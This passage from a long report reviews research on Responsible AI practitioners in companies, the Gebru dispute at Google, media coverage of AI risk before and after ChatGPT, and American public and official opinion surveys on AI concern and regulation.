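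The success of Responsible AI work was also hard to measure. Product teams reported clicks, new users and revenue, which do not necessarily rise when a model becomes fairer. Employees who spent months preventing a harmful launch therefore had little to show at their annual review. A few organisations had begun to review systems before release and train staff, but even there the work usually depended on a determined individual.

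In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) use the term "ethics entrepreneurs" for employees who try to establish a new practice through persuasion because they have no authority to require it. Ali conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked or had worked on Responsible AI. One interviewee, whom the paper calls Dave, would find out which member of a product team had the most influence before he presented any results. Another, Kate, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

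The interviewees described three main obstacles. Product managers controlled time and money and had launch dates to meet, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after a model was trained, when changing it was expensive. Companies rewarded what they could measure, so engineers who tried a fairness tool wanted a pass mark, perhaps 80% or 85%, but often no law or agreed standard set one. Finally, frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, broke up the personal relationships the work depended on.

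Ali and colleagues explain this through "decoupling", a sociological term for a gap between an organisation's official policy and either its daily practice or its results. For example, a head teacher can announce a new way of teaching without being in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a Responsible AI or AI ethics team at their own company.

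### How far to trust the interviews

Studies like these are good at showing how a problem arises, such as how a launch date set by senior managers leaves an ethics reviewer to choose between delaying a product and letting a fault through. They cannot show how common the problem is. For example, 11 of Rakova's 26 interviewees were volunteers, but the 26 were not a random sample, so this does not mean that about 40% of people doing such work across the industry were volunteers.

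The samples may also be biased in both directions. Ali's team contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so some of the most serious cases may be missing. But most interviewees cared enough about Responsible AI to discuss it for an hour, and such people are likely to want more staff and authority for it. One exception was a director at a large company, who told Ali he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

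Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, asked practitioners in Australia where ethical responsibility lay. Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed entrepreneurs at early-stage start-ups, whom research on large companies rarely covers. Vaast (2025), in *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, interviewed AI developers before and after ChatGPT's release.

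| Study | Interviews | Timing relative to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Orr and Davis | 21 AI practitioners in Australia | Before (published January 2020) |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 practitioners at 19 organisations | Before (late 2019) |
| Winecoff and Watkins | 23 start-up entrepreneurs | Before (published 2022) |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 technology workers, academics and consultants | Uncertain (published 2023, interviews undated) |
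| Vaast | 55 AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023 | Both before and after |

Many of the interviews in Ali's study probably took place before ChatGPT's release, since her team observed industry events during 2022 and the study was ready for a conference in June 2023. Its findings closely match those from 2019, which suggests that the obstacles existed before ChatGPT.

A much larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It covers 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025, more than 120 of which reported that companies gave Responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. The count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because many of the studies recruited similar people in similar ways, and only nine included participants from Asia. Still, the complaint recurs throughout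 the period.

Studies published up to 2022 often found developers who had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, while later studies found that more of them had. Deng and colleagues describe follow-up interviews by Vaast, in which 26 people she had first interviewed in 2020 saw a broad shift by 2023 towards taking AI ethics seriously. ChatGPT may have contributed to this shift, but so may three years of new company policies and European legislation.

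### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

By 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team. She wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the risks of ever larger language models, the technology that would underlie ChatGPT. They warned that training such models used a lot of energy, and that the models learned prejudices from collections of text too large for anyone to check. In November, Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees.

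Gebru and Google disagree about what happened next. By her account, managers would not tell her who had objected to the paper or let her answer the objections properly. She set conditions for removing her name and wrote that if Google could not meet them, she would arrange a leaving date after her holiday. Google immediately cut off her access. She said that Google had fired her and that she had not resigned.

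Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had given reviewers only a day before the deadline, when they needed two weeks. He also said that the paper ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. Google said that Gebru had offered to resign unless it met her conditions, including that it name everyone who had reviewed the paper, and that it had accepted. It brought her departure forward because she had emailed colleagues criticising its record on diversity, and a manager considered the email inconsistent with her role. Members of her team replied that Google had not enforced the two-week rule consistently.

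More than a thousand Google employees signed a letter in support of Timnit Gebru. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how the episode had led some staff to question their place at the company, but did not accept that Google had fired her. Scholars still describe the event differently. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) states that Google fired her, while Ali and colleagues write of her "departure".

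Both accounts agree that Google's managers could decide whether its ethics researchers put their names to a paper criticising a technology in which the company was investing heavily. Dean's objections may have been fair, but Google had a commercial interest in the decision. FAccT accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021, so outside reviewers did not share Google's view that it was unfit to publish.

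The dispute affected how other people judged their own position. Many of Ali's interviewees brought up Gebru, who is black, as evidence of the risks that people from marginalised groups take when they do this work. But a single dispute, complicated by an argument about diversity and management, is not enough to tell how often companies suppress criticism.

### Whether principles delayed regulation

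Some critics thought that weak principles were useful to companies because they were weak. They called this "ethics washing", which the journalist Khari Johnson defined as "fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in equitable AI systems". They argued that when a company publishes unenforceable principles and hires a few experts to apply them, the industry appears to be handling the problem, so legislators turn to something more urgent. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) reports a related suspicion that the new ethics roles and principles have had no significant effect on the technology.

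Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European expert group, made the accusation in 2019. He wrote that he and a colleague had drafted a list of uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, industry representatives objected to the phrase "red lines", and the final text listed only "critical concerns".

The review of 84 guidelines found that companies wrote about fairness and bias much more than about discrimination. A company that admits its software is biased is describing a technical fault, whereas discrimination is often illegal.

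Neither piece of evidence shows that principles delayed a law. Showing that would require an example of a law that legislators were ready to pass but dropped because of the principles. The interviews also suggest that many of the people hired to apply the principles were sincere, which is why Ali's team considers the usual ethics-washing story too simple. But a sincere employee without authority can still make a company look more careful than it is.

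Defenders of the principles reply that they gave later legislators words and categories to use. The Commission's proposal for the EU AI Act in April 2021 turned several of the experts' requirements, including human oversight and transparency, into duties for high-risk systems. It also banned social scoring by public authorities, one of the red lines that Metzinger had argued for without success. Lawmakers could probably have found the same words elsewhere, such as in data protection law. But the draft law came only two years after the voluntary text, so it is hard to argue that the principles delayed regulation in Europe for long. The charge of delay is more plausible in the United States, where no comparable federal bill was close to passing.

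Practitioners generally wanted legislation. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) report in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, a policy brief based on the same interviews, that ethics workers expected regulation to make senior managers take them seriously, particularly if it came with fines. Legal standards would also spare individual employees from deciding alone what was fair enough. Some interviewees worried about rules that would fit no company well, such as requiring all platforms to collect data on users' race or sex.

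There is some evidence that law influenced practitioners more than principles did. Privacy ranked only fifth among the principles in the 84 guidelines, but first in all four surveys of practitioners' priorities that Deng and colleagues found. They attribute this to existing privacy laws, and European practitioners often credited the EU's data protection regulation for what they knew. However, Australian practitioners said that their government's voluntary ethics principles had also shaped their thinking.

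### A large presence in policy and a small one in product teams

Responsible AI was therefore less "niche" than AI safety. Britain's 2021 strategy devoted one sentence to AI systems that might escape human control, while Responsible AI had principles endorsed by heads of government and an international partnership with a working group named after it. UNESCO's 193 member states also adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. Leaders had been signing statements about AI for more than four years before ChatGPT, although at summits that were mainly about other things.

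Inside companies, Responsible AI had job titles and published toolkits, but many of the people doing this work did it alone or without being paid for it, and product managers could ignore them. By contrast, much of the technical research on AI safety took place in the laboratories that built the most capable models, so its researchers may have been closer to the people making decisions there, even though governments had written less about AI safety.

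Responsible AI also had few binding rules specific to AI. A 2021 New York City law would require employers to have hiring software audited for bias, but it had not taken effect when ChatGPT came out. European governments and members of parliament were still negotiating over the European Commission's proposed AI law.

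## What analyses of news coverage show

News coverage is a better guide to what a legislator with no special interest in AI was likely to come across than principles, surveys of researchers or interviews, which record what specialists thought. Several teams have counted and coded stories about AI from around the time of ChatGPT's release. They found that coverage grew very quickly and became more worried in tone, but fear of extinction increased less than the front pages of May 2023 might suggest.

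### Coverage before ChatGPT

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) reviewed earlier research and found broad agreement that news coverage of AI began to climb steeply between 2014 and 2016, years before ChatGPT's release in 2022. One study they cite counted mentions of AI from 1991 to 2018 and found that about 40% were from 2018.

Most of this coverage was favourable. Stories about business, health care and education tended to be positive, while negative ones dealt with bias, lost jobs, war and loss of control. Fast and Horvitz, who studied 30 years of the New York Times, found that its coverage grew more optimistic after 2010, but Nguyen and Hekman found that established and specialist outlets slowly became more negative over the same decade. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that Fast and Horvitz also found rising concern about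 losing control of AI alongside rising hope for its use in medicine.

British newspapers linked AI to existential risk years before ChatGPT, but they rarely did so. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched them for articles that mentioned both subjects and found only about 200 over sixteen years, the earliest from 2007 and many from 2023. Reporters covered the 2012 founding of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which some tabloids called a centre for Terminator studies, and later the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. In English-language news generally, interest grew from about 2017.

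In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles about AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Coverage peaked in 2019, declined just before generative AI spread, and surged in 2023. Three trained coders also read 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of these articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. That balance depends heavily on the Wall Street Journal, which supplied almost half the sample and was by far the most positive of the three. The other two newspapers published more articles that stressed costs.

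In the year before ChatGPT, the most common complaint in leading American newspapers was that AI did not work very well, which 53% of the articles mentioned. About a quarter raised concerns about power and oversight, and another quarter about bias and inequality. Crime, war and security came up in about 10%, and faked news and images in 9%. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and just five mentioned mass unemployment. Overall, these newspapers gave much more space to the concerns of Responsible AI than to those of AI safety.

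### How much coverage grew

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with coverage from the six months after. They took a ranking of the most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that required a subscription, including the New York Times and the Washington Post. This left 18 sites, among them the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. They ran three Google searches for each site, using the terms "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Machine Learning". After removing duplicates and pages that did not discuss AI in the text, they had 5,846 articles.

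The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. In their abstract the researchers call this a tenfold increase, but the monthly figures give a factor of 6.4. Growth varied by outlet. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample predated the launch, and the five Indian sites had published very little on AI until then. BuzzFeed, which had already been covering AI, roughly tripled its output on the subject.

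The Google counts may favour the later months, because Google may rank recent pages higher and one of the three search terms was the name of a product that did not exist for the first half of the period. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) instead uses a sample from Muck Rack, a media database. The sample contains 1,682 headlines about AI from ten newspapers in Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States over the same twelve months. The number of headlines rose about fivefold, from 273 to 1,409. The search terms again included the names of new products, so this count may also be a little high, but Google's ranking cannot account for most of the increase.

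Coverage grew over the months after ChatGPT's launch. Sanguinetti and Palomo found 44 headlines in November 2022 and 446 in May 2023, with an increase every month. CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* (2023), an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, shows that online coverage of the chatbot rose sharply only in January and February. By then BuzzFeed had announced that it would use ChatGPT to make content, Microsoft was adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google was presenting a rival. On television, business channels covered chatbots more than the cable news networks did. Much of the early attention was therefore a response to the commercial race that ChatGPT had started, as well as to the product itself.

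At most of the 18 sites, between half and three-quarters of the articles after the launch mentioned ChatGPT. Even if only a quarter of all the articles did not mention it, that would be about 210 a month, well above the earlier average of 132. The counts don't show whether ChatGPT drew journalists towards AI in general or other events did so at the same time.

### More articles, or more alarming ones?

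Readers could have seen frightening stories about AI more often in 2023 simply because there were more stories about AI. Ryazanov and colleagues provide the figures needed to distinguish this effect from a change in the stories' content.

The researchers used frame semantics, a method from linguistics. A frame is a familiar type of situation with roles for the people and things in it. The word "warning", for example, evokes a situation in which a speaker warns somebody about a topic. In the headline "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the artists are the speaker and the use of such images is the topic. A program that labels frames automatically found 420,155 of them in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The researchers then selected the common frames related to danger, such as risk, weapons, deception and catastrophe.

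The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Multiplying each share by the monthly number of articles gives the number of such articles per month.

| | Six months before | Six months after | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI per month | 132 | 842 | 6.4 |
| Share with a danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% | 1.2 |
| Articles with a danger frame per month | about 50 | about 377 | 7.6 |

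Most of the rise in articles with a danger frame came from an increase in total coverage. If the share of articles with that frame had stayed at 37.7%, the sites would still have published about 317 of them each month. The increase in the share added about 60 more.

Some of that small change may reflect more discussion of AI per article rather than greater alarm. The average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times after it, and an article with more sentences about AI has more chances to contain a danger frame. The proportion of all frames that concern danger is a better measure, because longer discussion of AI does not by itself raise it. That proportion rose from 1.76% to 2.19%, so coverage did focus somewhat more on danger.

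A danger frame, however, can appear whether AI is the source of the danger or helps to counter it. Stories about software that helps criminals and software that detects wildfires early would both contain one. Two of the researchers therefore read 400 sentences with danger frames, half from each period, and judged AI's role in each. The first coder found that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The second coder's figures were 31% and 67.5%. They agreed on more than three-quarters of the sentences, and the shift is much too large to be due to chance in sampling.

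This makes the factor of 1.2 in the table look too low. Danger frames became about 1.25 times as common relative to other frames, and the share of danger sentences that blamed AI roughly doubled. Multiplying the two suggests that a passage about AI became between two and three times as likely to present it as a threat. This estimate is rough because it combines counts of frames with counts of sentences. The volume of coverage still mattered more, but someone who already read about AI regularly would easily have noticed the change in tone.

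The warning frame grew most, from 37 occurrences before the launch to 845 after it. Relative to other frames, it became three times as common. The frame usually appears when an article reports that somebody has issued a warning, so its growth depends partly on what prominent people decided to say. The pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google both came in the six months after the launch, and reporters who covered Hinton's fears did not necessarily share them. Frames for leaders also became more common, which is consistent with coverage shifting from technology to politics, though many of these leaders ran companies.

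### Which fears gained ground

Most of the growth in sentences about the dangers of AI came from mentions of specific abuses, such as fraudulent emails, deepfakes and cheating in exams, and from vague talk of unexplained "AI risks". Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of danger sentences with broad or unspecified threats about doubled, from 13% to 28% by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

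About 1.9% of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, the idea most closely tied to loss of control, both before and after the launch. But the number of articles mentioning it rose from 15 in the six months before the launch to 100 in the six months after. A politician who followed the news casually would have met the idea much more often in 2023, and that may matter more for the policy agenda than its share of coverage.

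The flat percentage is limited evidence about discussion of existential risk, because an article can discuss extinction without using the phrase "artificial general intelligence". The sample also ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so it leaves out nearly all the coverage that followed. Nerlich, who searched on 8 June, thought that discussion of existential risk had exploded that year.

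Studies that covered a longer period still found a similar balance. Bruinsma and colleagues coded 74 Swedish opinion pieces published up to October 2023, in which discussion of short-term risk grew more. They classed 31 as mainly about short-term risk, 11 as mainly about long-term risk and 32 as not mainly about risk. The long-term pieces came from a small group, including one mathematician who wrote four of them and several economists and philosophers. With so few articles, one prolific writer can noticeably change the result. Computer scientists wrote or co-wrote 15 pieces, none of them mainly about long-term risk.

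People who had worried about superintelligence for years also began to pay more attention to tangible dangers. Researchers sorted 884 posts about AI risk and alignment on LessWrong, the forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, from the year before ChatGPT's launch and the year after. They separated abstract dangers, such as a superintelligent system with the wrong goals, from tangible ones, such as criminals who use a chatbot to write malicious software. The share of posts that leaned towards tangible dangers rose from 28.5% to 39.5%, though abstract dangers still predominated in about six posts out of ten. A smaller shift in the same direction followed the release of GPT-4. A computer sorted the posts by comparing them with sample sentences, and it agreed with human readers in 34 of 40 test cases. The percentages are approximate because many posts discussed both kinds of danger.

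*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a larger study, shows which AI harms journalists wrote about most in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers collected articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to pick out 12,385 that described harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. They did not divide the results at ChatGPT's release, so the study does not show which harms received more coverage afterwards.

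Malicious use and social, economic and environmental harms were the two most common categories in every country except Israel, where discrimination and toxic content came a narrow second to malicious use. The share of articles covering social, economic and environmental harms ranged from 25% in Israel to 45% in South Africa, and the share covering malicious use ranged from 31% in the United States to 39% in Australia. Failures and limits of AI systems, the category that includes loss of control, never exceeded about 21%. That figure overstates the coverage of loss of control because the category also includes stories about chatbots with weak safeguards.

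The categories also hide political disagreements. Right-wing American outlets covered discrimination in 36% of their articles, compared with 25% for left-wing outlets. But the right-wing outlets often meant discrimination against conservatives, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. Both kinds of story count as attention to fairness, but a legislator would draft very different bills in response to them.

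Misuse drove much of the change on the 18 news sites, ranked first or second in all six countries, and was central to the tangible dangers that became more prominent on LessWrong. Because both AI safety and Responsible AI work on misuse, it is harder to say which field gained more. Extinction received far more coverage than before because everything about AI did. The evidence that its share of the coverage grew is weak, at least until the end of May 2023.

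### Comparisons with other papers and other news

The change in tone was not the same everywhere. Sanguinetti and Palomo built an "AI anxiety" index to measure the impression that AI is an alien force with a will of its own, which is more specific than negative feeling. The index uses nine features of a headline, including whether AI is the subject of the sentence, whether it performs a human action, whether the headline is phrased as a question or is about the future, and whether it mentions dangers such as human obsolescence. Headlines that name real people and places score lower.

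The index rose by 10.6% overall after the launch. It fell by 6.8% in the five national papers and rose by 61% in the five regional ones. The researchers suggest that papers with little experience covering AI reacted to the sudden interest with less balanced stories, while papers that had covered it for years were steadier.

That may be right, but the regional figure exaggerates the change. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish paper with the lowest score of the ten, already had 79 headlines before the launch, and its output almost doubled, while that of Germany's Münchner Merkur grew almost 38-fold. The regional average therefore moved towards papers that had always scored higher. Four of the five regional papers had individual rises of between 16% and 59%, all below the figure for the group. As with the danger frames, part of the apparent change in tone comes from changes in who was writing and how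 much.

None of these before-and-after studies includes a control group, such as news on other subjects from the same sites and months. If danger language also became more common in stories about banks or the weather, some of its rise in AI stories had nothing to do with AI. A control group would account for changes that affected all news, though it would not separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the pause letter.

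*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East with 4,000 articles on other subjects from the same outlets. The articles date from January 2022 to September 2024, a period mostly after ChatGPT's release. In North America, 33.1% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of the others.

This comparison has weaknesses. Piper and Pearman took the other articles from those their search for AI rejected, so some mention AI in passing. They also pooled the whole period, so AI coverage could have become much more negative after November 2022 and still have been less negative than other news on average. But their result is a good reason not to treat a high count of articles expressing worry as a sign that journalists were unusually hostile to AI. North American journalists drew cautionary lessons from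 AI stories 15 percentage points more often than journalists elsewhere, and the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for the more negative tone of the North American articles.

The studies of 18 news sites, six countries and four regions all used English-language articles, even for places where most people read the news in another language. This probably makes the worry look more universal than it was. The three highest-scoring papers of the ten in the anxiety index were all in English: the Manchester Evening News, the Guardian and the New York Times. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study that found constant themes of national pride and optimism in Chinese state-aligned media, and almost no mention of risk.

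## What repeated surveys of the public and of officials show

Unlike counts of news articles, surveys can show whether people became more worried about AI, if they asked similar samples the same question before and after November 2022. The few that did found that concern and support for regulation had both risen by the middle of 2023. However, polls up to late 2026 found that very few American voters ranked AI among their main priorities.

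### A single jump in American concern

The Pew Research Center asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results since 2021. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

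| Field dates | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

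The 2022 survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's release, so the release had not yet noticeably changed opinion. The 14-point rise came over the next seven and a half months, a period that also included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's resignation and the Statement on AI Risk. In that time, the share of people equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, and the share mainly excited fell by five.

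Concern rose by one point in the year before the jump and stayed within two points of its new level for the three years after it. This suggests that something particular to early 2023 changed people's minds, rather than concern growing steadily over many years, and that the change lasted. It also suggests that the far more capable models released since had little effect on the overall balance of opinion. Perhaps many people formed a view of AI when they first had reason to think about it and then kept it.

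Although concern plateaued overall, between 2023 and 2026 it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The original jump had been 13 to 16 points in every age group. Expectations about work may partly explain the later divergence, since 73% of adults under 30 now expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% in 2024.

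Pew's question also records which feeling is stronger, but not how strong it is, so someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Quinnipiac University's polls did show a recent change. In March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

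### Local officials came to favour regulation

Elected officials changed their views over much the same period. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys of random samples of county, municipal and township officials, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
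| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points between the years, so the overall rise in support for regulation is well beyond sampling error. The figures for each party are less precise. The nine-point rise among Democrats is only slightly larger than chance could explain. Republican support rose much more, but the difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant in the researchers' test, so the parties may have converged less than the table shows.

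The two waves surveyed different people, so they can show that officials' average opinion moved, but not which officials changed their minds. An 18-point rise could mean that 18% of officials began to support regulation, or that 25% did while 7% stopped supporting it. Some of the change may also come from elections that replaced officials between the waves, or from a change in who was willing to answer a survey about AI. The party mix cannot explain the rise, because Republicans made up slightly more of the 2023 sample, which by itself would have lowered support. Surveying new people also ensured that no one's answers in 2023 were influenced by having considered the same questions in the survey a year earlier.

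The researchers found no statistically significant change in the effects that officials expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050, or in their support for any particular policy. To keep the survey short, they showed each official only five of fifteen policies, so each policy received about 170 answers in each year. They could easily have missed a change of less than ten points, but they would probably have detected one as large as the rise in general support for regulation.

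Local officials seem to have become more willing to endorse regulating AI in general, but not much more supportive of any particular rule. Many of the rules were already popular with them before ChatGPT was released. Across both years, 80% supported stricter data privacy regulation and 72% supported rules to make sure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. But more than half of all the officials thought it unlikely that their own local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so supporting these rules committed them to little.

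### LaMDA as a rival explanation

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, runs the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,232 American adults who answered it in November and December 2021 with 1,169 others who answered it in April and May 2023. The share who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 51% to 59%, and the share who thought it might harm future generations rose from 69% to 75%.

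These increases are smaller than Pew's, partly because the questions are easier to agree with. Most people already agreed a year before ChatGPT that AI "may be harmful", so the public was uneasy about AI in 2021, even though only 37% told Pew they were more concerned than excited.

Another well-known event fell between the two AIMS waves. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning it could have experiences such as happiness and suffering, and that it needed legal protection. Google fired him, and people around the world discussed the case. AIMS alone cannot separate the effect of this dispute from that of ChatGPT.

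The share of people who believed that existing AI systems are sentient did not change significantly between 2021 and 2023, when it was only 19%. It would probably have risen if the dispute over Lemoine's claims had greatly influenced the public. Respondents did rate AI slightly higher for having feelings, at 36.5 on a 100-point scale, up from 33.7 in 2021. The dispute could still have frightened people without persuading them, so the timing of Pew's surveys is better evidence. In December 2022, six months after Lemoine's claims, concern was only one point higher than a year earlier. This is also evidence against the image generators that spread in the summer of 2022 being a main cause of the jump in concern.

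### Whether the news made people worry

News coverage of AI took on a more worried tone in early 2023, and the American public also became more worried. Testing whether the coverage alarmed readers requires following the same people over time and knowing what they read.

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) examined whether ChatGPT had set off a moral panic in the Netherlands. A moral panic is a period of intense and mostly negative public debate that exaggerates a threat. The researchers collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that eleven Dutch news organisations published between January and October 2023, and used a program to classify each sentence that mentioned the chatbot as negative, neutral or positive. Over the same months, they surveyed a panel of Dutch adults about ChatGPT four times. After quality checks, the panel shrank from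 1,212 people to 750.

Participants had reported how many days a week they read each newspaper or news site. The researchers multiplied these figures by the number of articles about ChatGPT that each outlet had published in the four weeks before a survey, and by how positive or negative the articles were. This gave a rough estimate of the amount and tone of the coverage each person had seen. The researchers could then test whether people's opinions moved towards the tone of what they had read, controlling for their opinions in the previous survey.

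News coverage helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. By January or February 2023, 56% of the panel had heard of it. The researchers' model predicts that, among people who had not, 54% of those with high exposure to the coverage would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. But exposure had no detectable influence on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse, or on how large an effect they expected. Over the year, participants became slightly more positive about it and expected a somewhat smaller effect on society. The researchers found no clear sign of a moral panic among journalists or the public.

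This result fits Bernard Cohen's remark that the press succeeds mainly in telling people what to think about. But the study is weak evidence that news coverage has no effect on worry. People remember their reading habits imperfectly, which makes real effects harder to detect. The study also compares people who read more news with people who read less, so it would miss the effect of a message that reached everyone, for instance through friends who had seen the news. Dutch coverage did not become more negative during 2023, so it gave readers little new cause for alarm. The study cannot rule out that more frightening coverage had a stronger effect in the United States.

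### Worried, but not voting on it

In a supplementary AIMS survey of 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023, 72% agreed that AI safety is among the most important issues in the world today. But people can agree with a statement they are given without ranking AI above other problems. Researchers call the importance people give to an issue its salience, and a widely shared concern can have very low salience.

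In polls before the American midterm elections of November 2026, few voters named AI as their top issue. In July, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear candidates discuss, and let them answer in their own words. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists every issue that at least 4% of voters named. Economic issues came first with 29%, and AI is not on the list. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts to choose the most important issue for Congress, and 1% chose AI.

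More people choose AI when they can pick as many issues as they like. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. In the same poll, 85% counted the economy and 64% the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The results are compatible, because about a third of Americans can think AI matters a great deal while almost none put it first. Candidates seeking votes will pay more attention to the issues voters put first.

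After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their choice. AI came last, at 1%, according to Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, who was speaking in a discussion that Mills (2026) describes in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

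Many more Americans support regulating AI than are interested in voting based on the issue. In September 2026, 86% told Quinnipiac they supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest figure for any of the twelve subjects Pew asked about. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit.

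### Jobs, misinformation and extinction

Work has become the most persistent public worry in these surveys. In June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac found a steeper rise in the share who expected fewer job opportunities, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. A smaller share feared that AI would make their own job obsolete, but that share also rose, from 21% to 30%, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*

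Local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 had a different order of concerns. For 2025 to 2050, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected it to increase misinformation, and 48% expected fewer jobs in their own community. Surveillance and misinformation are both familiar subjects in Responsible AI work.

Extinction is the hardest of these worries to measure. In the supplementary AIMS survey, 48% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". This probably overstates how many American adults sincerely expected extinction, since they ranked the cost of living far above AI. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and 57% of the same sample also agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems. The survey ran while the Statement on AI Risk was in the news, which may have raised the figure further. The result shows that many people accepted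 extinction as a possibility in 2023, but it is weak evidence of how often they thought about it.

Policies aimed at the most extreme dangers are nevertheless popular. In the 2023 survey, 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These answers do not measure belief in existential risk, because people may also support a ban out of fear for their jobs, distrust of the companies or dislike of the idea of a machine that outthinks them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that support for restrictions was lower among people who trusted AI companies more and higher among those who trusted the government more.

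Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said voters had a general sense that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than anger about any one thing AI had done.

### Whether public pressure came before policy

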